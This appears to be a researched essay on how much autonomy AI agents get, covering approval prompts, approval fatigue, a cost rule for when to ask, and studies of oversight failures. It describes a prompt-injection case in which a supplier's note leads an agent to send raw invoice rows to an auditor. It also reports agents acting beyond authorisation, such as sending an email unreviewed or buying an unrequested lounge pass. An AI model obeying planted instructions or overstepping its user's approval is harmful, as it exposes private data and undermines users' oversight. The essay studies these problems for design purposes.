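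Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Presumably they stepped in less because less went wrong. The intervention rate is therefore a poor measure of how carefully users supervise an AI unless we also know how many problems there were to catch.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news account of the study, notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. They may be watching those turns closely, or not at all. Many heavy users of a coding agent seem to keep some oversight after they stop approving each action. The quality of that oversight is unknown because Anthropic counted interruptions, not the mistakes that users missed.

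Software is also a favourable case because a developer can run tests and compare versions before she releases anything. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the output requires the same expertise as producing it. With payments, an interruption may also come too late. The bookkeeper can't test a payment first, and by the time she notices a wrong one in the log, the money may have left the account.

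### The deployment overhang

Anthropic claims that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. Its case rests partly on METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. We can't conclude from these two figures that even the boldest users stop the agent after 42 minutes when it could safely have gone on for five hours.

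The five hours are human working time, and the 42 minutes are the agent's. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it can finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, which would explain the gap.

The length of a turn also depends on much more than permission. A request for a one-line fix produces a short turn however much the developer trusts the agent. Turns end when Claude finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user steps in. A faster model shortens turns, even for users who have just given it more freedom.

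An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as METR's horizon. Handing over a task of that length makes sense only if a success would help the user more than a failure would hurt her. That may be true of a prototype she can throw away but is unlikely for a payment run, so a bookkeeper who refuses to delegate at that success rate isn't being too cautious.

Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. In a footnote, it says that it does not try to draw conclusions from comparing them, and that it included the comparison for readers who know METR's number and wonder why this one is so much lower. That caution is better justified than the main text's claim that the two measures together suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle.

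Turn length didn't jump after new releases, which is better evidence for an overhang, though indirect. Users change their habits at different times, so overall turn length can rise smoothly even if each person's behaviour changes abruptly after a release. A gradual rise also doesn't show whether earlier turns were too short.

Users are probably too cautious with some tasks, such as when a bookkeeper still approves the same electricity bill every month after two years of correct ones. To show that users are too cautious in general, researchers would need a different kind of study, one that gives comparable users AIs with different amounts of autonomy and measures both the work completed and the damage done.

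### Trust that depends on the action

*Assistant or Actor?* examined how a person's trust varies from task to task, whereas surveys and logs are mostly used to measure a person's overall level of trust. Twenty computer-science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that could do such a wide range of things. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

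| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest feature of the email task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still felt it should have stopped for a review. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without her authorisation. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that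 the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

A mistake in the submission check could have hurt a student's grade, yet its ratings were close to those for finding a deadline, so high stakes alone did not produce this reaction to the email. The researchers think the email differed because it couldn't be undone and because another person saw it, but they admit they cannot separate these causes. In the submission check, the agent only identified a file and left the student to decide whether to submit it. The email was also the only message to a professor, which made it socially awkward.

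The email also got the lowest success rating, so poor quality may explain some of the drop in trust. It probably doesn't explain much of the demand for approval, because the schedule had the second-lowest success rating and students were no keener to approve it than to approve the tasks the agent did almost perfectly.

The study has other limits. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the agent sent its emails from a test account. This version of OpenClaw sent messages without showing them to the students first, so they were partly reacting to one product's design. The researchers expect less technical people to object at least as strongly. That is plausible, but the reaction may also fade with familiarity, and students who want to approve emails at first might eventually stop reading the approval requests.

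For the invoice assistant, the results suggest asking users about particular actions instead of AI in general. The sole trader might let it search her mailbox and recommend a payment date, but still want to see every payment before it goes out. A designer who asked for one overall level of trust would give the assistant too little autonomy for searching or too much for paying. The distrusters in Edelman's survey gave nearly the same answer for every task, while students who had just watched an agent work distinguished sharply between tasks. This comparison is loose because the questions differed.

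### How mistakes and control affect use

Trust also changes when the system makes a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) summarises the researchers' earlier experiments, in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Most chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. Once they had seen it make errors, they were much more likely to choose the human, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. The researchers named this algorithm aversion.

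By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and notes how widely they already rely on algorithms for directions, music and even dates. The two findings may be compatible, since Dietvorst's participants also favoured the algorithm until they saw it fail. If so, the sole trader might accept the invoice assistant on her first day and drop it after its first wrong payment, even if she used to mistype more payments herself.

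In the 2016 experiments, Dietvorst and his co-authors tested whether people would keep using an imperfect algorithm if they had some control over it. They asked 288 participants to predict how 20 real high-school students ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, and the researchers told them its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% used the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

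A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. Cutting the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. People who chose the model didn't use all the control they had. For example, those allowed 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

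Participants with some control also predicted more accurately because more of them used the model, not because they improved its forecasts. An earlier draft of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues includes a similar experiment on airline passenger numbers. Letting participants change half of the forecasts as much as they liked raised use of the model from 47% to 77% but left accuracy about the same. Some participants made large, unhelpful changes, and small adjustments to every forecast worked better.

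The effect lasted beyond the first choice. In a third experiment, participants completed a round of forecasts and saw how well they had done before choosing a method for the next round. Those who had been able to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to use it again.

A designer could apply this by letting the bookkeeper move each payment date by a day or two. She would probably be more willing to use the assistant, and such a small change would rarely do harm. But the model in the experiments usually forecast better than the participants, so they benefited from using it more. If the assistant is bad at reading her clients' invoices, the same control could lead her to rely on it more without helping her correct its mistakes. Increased use is therefore weak evidence that a control is good. A designer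 also needs to know which errors the control lets the user fix, since moving the date won't correct a wrong account number.

### Who should change the setting

Since trust changes with use and with the task, a product's settings have to keep changing too. In an adaptable product, the user changes them, while an adaptive product changes them itself, based on signs such as the user's past decisions or its own uncertainty. For example, the bookkeeper might raise the limit for unattended payments from £100 to £500 herself, or the assistant might stop asking about electricity bills after she has approved 200 in a row.

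Few experiments appear to compare the two directly for AI agents. The forecasting experiments partly support adaptable products, because people used the model more when they had some control over its output. However, the participants adjusted individual forecasts, not a setting for how independently the model could act.

The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Adam and colleagues on whether the user or the system starts the delegation of a task. *Assistant or Actor?* reports that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start it themselves. When the system starts it, they may react against it as they would against a restriction of their freedom. These results favour adaptable settings for users' satisfaction, but don't show whether an adaptive system would divide the work more accurately.

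Resistance is likely to be strongest among the people who trust AI least. In Edelman's survey, 71% of British respondents who distrust AI and 67% of American ones felt that generative AI was being forced on them. An assistant that gave itself more freedom without telling them would confirm their suspicion. Researchers documented a related problem in automated cockpits, where pilots were surprised and confused when the automation took correct but unexpected actions.

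Adaptable settings, however, depend on people understanding and using them. The student study favours separate permissions for each type of action, but warns that too many choices may lead people to settle for something overly permissive or overly restrictive. Few people seem to want either extreme. Of the 64 students who answered the study's screening survey, 6% preferred full delegation and 5% full manual control, while 42% were comfortable sharing control and a third wanted mostly manual control with some help.

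A system may also have information the user lacks, for example that this month's invoice has an unfamiliar layout. Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, which is a simple kind of adaptive behaviour because the agent temporarily reduces its own autonomy without changing the user's settings. The evidence for this pattern is observational. Anthropic adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may account for some of its pauses.

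If the assistant becomes too bold, it may send a client's money to the wrong account, whereas if it becomes too cautious, the bookkeeper only has to answer an extra question. A reasonable design would therefore let the assistant lower its own autonomy but require the user's agreement to raise it. After 200 correct electricity bills, for example, it could offer to pay the next ones without asking, up to a limit the bookkeeper chooses. Users are bad at noticing such patterns, so the product would track them and leave the decision to her.

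No experiment described here tests that combination, and its success would depend on what the assistant counts as evidence. One suggestion in the student study is that an agent could infer what it may do from a user's past approvals and interventions. Approvals are easy to collect, but if the bookkeeper stopped reading the requests after the first 50, her other 150 approvals show only that she kept clicking. The assistant should base its offer on whether the payments were right, which it can learn from supplier statements and corrected entries in the accounts.

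## Deciding which actions need a person

An assistant that offers to stop asking about electricity bills needs a way to decide which questions are worth the bookkeeper's time. Each question takes her half a minute, but acting without asking may lose a client's money. In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a way to compare such losses, and a simplified version gives designers a rule they can apply with basic arithmetic.

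### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software in which a person and an automated service share the work. Its example is LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened. If the message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this.

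LookOut could act, ask or do nothing, and the value of each depended on whether the user wanted an appointment. Horvitz scored every outcome from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented, but they follow the order he considered typical.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its two scores, weighted by how likely each case is. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth *p*, asking is worth 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*p*. Doing nothing is therefore best when *p* is below about 33%, asking is best between 33% and 80%, and acting is best above 80%. If the program can't ask, it should act when *p* is above 62.5%.

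These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is absorbed in other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. If she is in a hurry, a failure to help does her more harm, and the threshold for acting falls. LookOut came with default scores, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

Several of the other principles reduce the harm from mistakes. One is to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An invoice assistant that is unsure of an amount could prepare a draft and leave the amount blank. Another principle concerns timing. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages because users wanted more time to read them. If the user ignored its question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared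 without acting.

LookOut mostly had to guess whether the user wanted help at all, and a wrong guess did little harm because she could edit the appointment before saving it. The invoice assistant already has a job to do, so its main choice is between acting and asking first. Doing nothing only postpones the problem, because someone has to pay the bill, and a wrong payment costs money.

### A rule for when to ask

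Let *p* be the chance that the action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *c* the cost of asking a person, and *d* the chance that the person catches an error when asked.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks, the user pays *c* every time, and the errors she misses still do their damage, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

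*c* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*

Suppose the assistant gets 99% of payments right, each wrong payment costs $500, and the bookkeeper catches every error she is asked about. Each check takes her half a minute, which costs $0.50 at $60 an hour. Asking saves an average of 0.01 × 1 × $500 = $5.00 per payment and costs $0.50, so the assistant should ask.

The conclusion holds even if any one number changes by a fairly large amount. Asking is still worthwhile unless the loss falls below $50, the assistant's accuracy rises above 99.9%, or the bookkeeper catches fewer than one error in ten. The assumption that the bookkeeper catches every error is idealised, because people miss some errors, and they miss more as the number of questions grows.

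The next table keeps *c* at $0.50 and *d* at 1 and varies the action and the customer. The figures are again invented.

| Action | Customer | *p* | *L* | Asking saves | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a bill in a folder | Any | 0.95 | $2 | $0.10 | No |
| Pay the usual electricity bill | Bookkeeper | 0.999 | $100 | $0.10 | No |
| Pay a $500 bill | Hospital, which usually gets a wrong payment back | 0.99 | $40 | $0.40 | No |
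| Pay a $500 bill | Sole trader, who would miss a week's work without the money | 0.99 | $2,000 | $20 | Yes |
| Pay a supplier whose bank details have changed | Bookkeeper | 0.90 | $5,000 | $500 | Yes |

The assistant makes the most mistakes per action when it pays suppliers with new bank details. Filing has the second-highest error rate, but the assistant can file without asking because mistakes there cost so little. Whether it should ask before a payment differs between the hospital and the sole trader, even when the model and the payment are the same. The cost of a question varies too. If the sole trader needs five minutes to understand one, it costs her about $5, and it would be better to explain the question than to stop asking.

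A single value of *p* for all payments can also mislead. Suppose the bookkeeper makes 1,100 payments of $500 each, 1,000 to familiar suppliers and 100 to new ones. The assistant is right 99.9% of the time on familiar suppliers but only 90% of the time on new ones, so its overall accuracy is 99%, as before. Asking about every payment costs $550 and prevents 11 errors, worth $5,500. Asking only about new suppliers costs $50 and prevents 10 of those errors, worth $5,000. The other 1,000 questions cost $500 and save $500, so the bookkeeper would gain nothing from them on average, and they would probably make her less attentive to the questions about new suppliers.

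### What the rule leaves out

People sometimes reject correct actions. If the bookkeeper wrongly rejects 2% of correct payments and each rejection leads to a $30 late fee, this adds 0.99 × 0.02 × $30, or about $0.59 per payment, to the cost of asking, more than doubling it. Asking is still worthwhile in the original example, but no longer worthwhile for a loss of $100. Delay also raises the cost of asking. If a question arrives while the bookkeeper is on holiday, a correct payment can be late even if she eventually approves it.

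The rule also depends on whose losses *L* includes. When the bookkeeper uses the assistant, her clients' money is at risk, but the questions take up her time. If *L* includes only her own losses, the assistant will ask too rarely. It will also ask too rarely before sending an email that could reveal one client's debts to another. A designer should include the harm to people who never see the question, even though they are not the product's customers.

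Expected loss can understate how much a rare catastrophe matters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100,000 adds only $0.10 to the expected loss on each payment, which is too little on its own to justify asking a person for approval. But a small firm that would go bankrupt has good reason to give that loss more weight. A spending cap suits this case better than an approval request, because it still works when nobody is reading carefully.

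The most serious weakness is that designers rarely know *p* precisely. For a $500 loss, the assistant can stop asking once its error rate is below 0.1%. To be 95% confident of that, a user would need to see about 3,000 payments in a row without an error. The hospital makes that many in about 11 days, but the sole trader would need more than 12 years.

A good forgery can fool the agent, so its own confidence isn't a safe substitute for such a record. For payments that an attacker might target, a designer should use a cautious fixed value of *p* and not lower it, even when an invoice looks convincing.

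### An action table

Few designers can estimate four numbers for every action, but they can sort actions into groups with similar losses, give each group a starting rule, and list the circumstances that change that rule. The table below shows this for the invoice assistant.

| Action | Starting rule | Be stricter if | Be looser if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Act freely within the accounts the user has connected | The material is confidential, or comes from an unfamiliar website that may contain planted instructions | Already free |
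| Drafting | Act freely | Saving the draft alerts someone, or a timer will send it | Already free |
| Reversible changes, such as recoding a bill | Act, then report | The change affects many records, or others will rely on it before anyone checks | Only the user sees the record |
| Messages to others | Ask, showing the text and recipients | The message makes a promise or contains private facts | It is a fixed receipt to a known supplier |
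| Payments | Ask, showing the payee, account and amount | The payee or bank details are new | It is a regular bill, in its usual range and below a cap |
| Deletion | Ask, or archive instead | No copy remains | The user can restore the item easily |

Four properties move an action between rows, and each works through one or more of the numbers in the rule.

*L* depends on whether the user can undo the action. If she can, the loss is usually the time and money spent undoing it, plus any harm done in the meantime. Deleting a duplicate invoice from a system that keeps deleted files for 30 days is therefore closer to recoding a bill than to destroying a record. But the user has to notice in time. If the bank will recall a payment only within an hour, the payment is practically irreversible for someone who doesn't check her phone until Friday.

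Reach is the number of people, records or accounts that an action affects. A wrong change to one supplier's address may take a minute to fix, while the same change applied to 400 suppliers can take a day. The assistant may make either change with a single tool call, so a designer who classifies tools only by name will miss this difference.

Visibility is how quickly the user will notice an error. A misspelled supplier name is obvious in the next report, but a wrong tax code can stay in the accounts until an inspector finds it. An undo button doesn't help with an error nobody has noticed, so the AI may need to ask before making a change that is reversible but hard to see, or at least report it prominently afterwards. For messages, visibility to other people also matters, because the recipient may read an email before the sender can withdraw it.

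Ambiguity lowers *p*. "Pay invoice 4417 today" is hard to misread, but "deal with the Patel invoices" could mean filing, paying or disputing them. The assistant should ask the bookkeeper which she wants before it starts. If it only requests approval at the end, she might see the correct amount and account number and approve a bill she had meant to dispute.

A table of this kind covers actions one at a time, so it can miss their combined effect. Three messages may each reveal a harmless detail about a client but together identify the client. Ten small payments can each stay under a limit that would have stopped one large payment. A product therefore also needs running totals, such as the amount paid to one supplier this week.

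### What consumer agents ask about

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the state of the world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as banking or email, "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, including transfers between financial accounts.

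These controls broadly match the lower rows of the action table, but add a row for actions the agent should refuse because the losses could be too high to rely on a confirmation. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that required it. The company considers this an underestimate because its test wrongly counted many correct cases as failures. Among critical actions, it asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It refused less dependably, turning down 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of its predecessor, Operator.

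The confirmation figures measure only whether the agent asked when it should have. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, so the figures don't show how many needless questions users had to answer. They also come from the vendor's tests of its own product. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside description of the product, notes that the agent could sometimes go ahead after asking for feedback and getting none. LookOut gave up when it got no answer, which is the better choice if the next step is a payment.

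OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work. The replacement has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the user closes her own. In an earlier edition of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that required no sign-in or payment. The current edition covers sites where the user signs in, and its examples include reconciling invoices and updating accounting records.

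ChatGPT Work's cloud browser asks for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. Permission to use a website is a separate setting. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* also reports that ChatGPT asks by default before it uses a new site, and that a user who allows the site must still confirm consequential actions there. Separating the two permissions suits users whose trust depends on the action, like the students who tested OpenClaw.

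Apps connected to ChatGPT have finer settings, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists as "always ask", "allow reading", "allow low-risk actions" and "allow everything". Actions that can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo may need extra review. Examples include sending a message, making a purchase, and creating, editing or deleting a record. This guidance is stricter than the action table, which lets the assistant recode a bill and report it afterwards. OpenAI leaves "allow everything" out of the standard account-wide setting, although it may be available for an individual app. ChatGPT may also deny a risky request without letting the user approve it.

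OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, which covers functions that websites offer directly to ChatGPT, has a separate rule for disclosing sensitive information. Even if the user has already approved the task, ChatGPT explains what it will send, where and why, and asks for permission immediately before sending it. If the bookkeeper had agreed that the assistant should query a bill, it would still need to ask before attaching a client's bank statement.

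Rules that cover many actions inevitably lead to some questions that aren't worth asking. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user complains of having to confirm every change to the status or estimate of a task in Notion, a note-taking and planning app, and always approving. If 1% of such changes are wrong and each takes a minute to correct, a question saves about a cent of the user's time on average, while answering it takes perhaps five seconds, or eight cents. The complaint comes from only one user, but these estimates support it. The post suggests remembering approval for one type of action, for selected databases or for 30 minutes.

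### Asking only when there is a risk

An agent that asks less often saves users time, but it might also make them feel less in charge. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 450 people in the United States. Each participant had an agent write five messages for them in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Beforehand, they had given the researchers real details about themselves, including three they did not want the others in the chat to know, such as a debt or a medical appointment.

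The researchers varied what the agent knew and when it asked for approval, which gave nine groups of 50 participants. The agent knew everything, only what the participant was willing to share, or nothing personal. One version asked the participant to approve or edit every message. A "risk-contingent" version held a message for approval if a second AI model detected sensitive information in it, and otherwise sent it without asking. A fully autonomous version sent every message while the participant watched. The second model's warnings worked the same way in all the groups, so the first two versions differed only in how they treated messages without a warning.

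Among participants whose agent knew everything, those with the risk-contingent version felt more in control than those whose agent always asked, by 0.48 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). They also reported less concern about privacy (by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale) and more trust (by 0.49). Participants with the fully autonomous version didn't differ significantly from those whose agent always asked in privacy concern, trust or willingness to use the agent.

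Perceived control is how much influence people said they had over their information. The results are less favourable on whether they actually kept private information out of the chat. The table covers the three groups of 50 people whose agent knew everything. Everyone in these groups had at least one private item in their agent's messages.

| Number of people, out of 50 | Always asked | Asked when it detected a risk | Never asked |
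|---|---|---|---|
| Said afterwards that the messages contained sensitive information | 31 | 34 | 29 |
| Said so and had removed at least one private item | 30 | 28 | Could not edit |
| Had at least one leak that the second model missed | 15 | 21 | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the risk-contingent version helped people identify leaks, but the difference from the version that always asked is three people out of 50, which could easily be chance. Slightly fewer people in the risk-contingent group both noticed a leak and removed something, though that difference is also too small to mean much.

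The last row matters more because when the second model missed a leak, the risk-contingent agent sent the message without asking, while the agent that always asked still showed it to the participant, who could edit it. So 21 of the 50 people who felt more in control had something private sent without a chance to stop it. In this respect they had less actual control than the group that approved every message, whether or not that group would have caught the leaks.

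The gain in perceived control also seems to depend on the agent having private data. The researchers' regression coefficients imply that, without such data, privacy concern was about one point higher with the risk-contingent version than with the one that always asked. The second model had almost nothing to flag in that case, so participants probably saw an agent that never consulted them. In the groups where the agent always asked and had no sensitive data, 86% of participants felt in control, the highest share in the experiment.

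Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and weaken their sense of control. That may be true of a product someone uses all day, but five messages are hardly enough to tire anyone. The agent that knew everything leaked something in about half of its messages, so even the risk-contingent version asked for approval on roughly two of the five. An invoice assistant with 99% accuracy would ask far less often, and people might react differently to a weekly question. The chat was also a simulation, so the leaks revealed nothing to real relatives.

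How well such an agent protects its user depends on the detector. The experiment's detector missed 61 of 377 leaks and gave only three false alarms in 2,250 messages. GPT-5.5, a newer model, caught 98% of the leaks in the same messages, but only 78% of its warnings were correct. At these rates, an agent using GPT-5.5 would ask about 157 more questions and flag 54 more leaks. The switch is worthwhile if preventing one leak matters more to the user than avoiding three extra questions, which is probably true for a medical appointment but may not be for a hotel budget.

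The bookkeeper can also use the asking rule to decide when a detector is enough for payments. If the invoice assistant is 99% accurate overall and has a detector that catches wrong payments as well as the experiment's detector caught leaks, about 0.16% of payments would be wrong and unflagged. That assumption is optimistic, because the participants had listed their secrets in advance and nobody has a list of future forgeries. At $0.50 a question, asking about unflagged payments too would be worthwhile only when an error cost more than about $300, up from $50 without the detector. The bookkeeper could then have the assistant ask about every payment above $300 but only about flagged payments below it.

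## Approval prompts and why people stop reading them

Under the asking rule, a question about a $500 payment was worth $5.00, assuming the bookkeeper catches every wrong payment the assistant shows her. Most products ask with an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. The question is worth far less if nobody reads the prompt, and people who answer many prompts tend to pay less attention to each one, a decline known as approval fatigue.

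### From tool call to click

According to Anthropic's documentation, the software around the model in Claude Code checks each tool call the agent requests against its permission rules. Reading a file in the project needs no approval. In manual mode, the user must approve file changes and most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with an automated reviewer instead, so fewer users now see approval prompts.

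A typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say yes, no, or yes with no further prompts for commands that start the same way. She can add a comment to a plain yes or no. If she explains a refusal, Claude gets the explanation and keeps working.

To judge an approval request, a user needs to know what the command will do, whether it fits the task she set, and whether she could undo it. The prompt gives her little of this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show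 only a raw command on a single line.

Sometimes the fact a user needs isn't part of the action she is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. Its user has told it to send the outside auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so she would have no reason to refuse even if she read every word of the prompt.

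### What "always allow" does to later prompts

If a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again", the permission lasts into future sessions on the same project for a shell command, but only until the end of the session for file edits, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. The prompt offers the longer-lasting permission only when it can show everything that permission would allow.

Users can also write their own rules, which are often much broader. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes, so in practice allowing one permits almost as much as allowing any command. Such a rule removes hundreds of prompts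 for harmless commands, but it also removes the rare prompt that the user should have refused.

In many other products, "always allow" covers a whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent search files in her sales folder, and the same permission later lets it search her entire home folder. The researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers and found 291 tool calls that went beyond what the user had originally approved. "Always allow" would have stopped none of them. Not all 291 were harmful, and the researchers identified them using the definition behind their own competing product. Still, the result follows from how the permission works, because it checks only which tool the agent uses, not what the agent does with it.

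Choosing "always allow" is often a poor indication of what the user wants. Of the 16 people in Li and colleagues' user study, 13 said they used it just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

### Approval rates

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. It also found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

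A high approval rate doesn't prove on its own that people have stopped reading the prompts. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, of which 30 are bad. A perfect reader refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but lets about 29 of the bad commands through. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users read less, or that newer models propose fewer commands worth refusing.

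The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that users are willing to say no. But users have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, while hardly anyone has a preference about whether to run the tests.

The bypass figure also has more than one explanation. Anthropic recommends bypassing checks only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't do damage. Some of the 25% were presumably following that advice, but others were less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports, and in 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

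### The planted-command study

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

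The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, so a tester checking its decisions would have caught about one in twenty of its mistakes.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before seeing it, some of the decline reflects differences between testers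 rather than fatigue.

With over a thousand testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The study's source and setting raise more serious doubts. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the study in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. The project was artificial, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a dangerous command could do little harm in a test environment. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her own company's database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

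Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't make them safe, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the reviewer would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

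People did better in two experiments outside coding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of harmful requests.

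These higher rates probably overstate how well people would do in everyday use. Bad requests made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment and half of those in Hossain and colleagues', so participants had good reason to stay alert. Both sessions were also too short to tire anyone much. By contrast, an invoice assistant that is 99% accurate makes one bad request in a hundred, day after day. Some participants in Yan's experiment may also have wanted the lounge pass, so that figure doesn't measure attention alone.

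### What an unread prompt is worth

The table applies the asking rule to two earlier examples, the bookkeeper's ordinary $500 payment and her payment to a supplier with new bank details, using the catch rates from these studies. The rates are illustrative, since none of the studies measured how well bookkeepers check payments.

| Share of errors caught | Where the rate comes from | Value for an ordinary payment | Value with new bank details |
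|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The original assumption | $5.00 | $500 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | $2.25 | $225 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, overall | $0.68 | $68 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | $0.25 | $25 |

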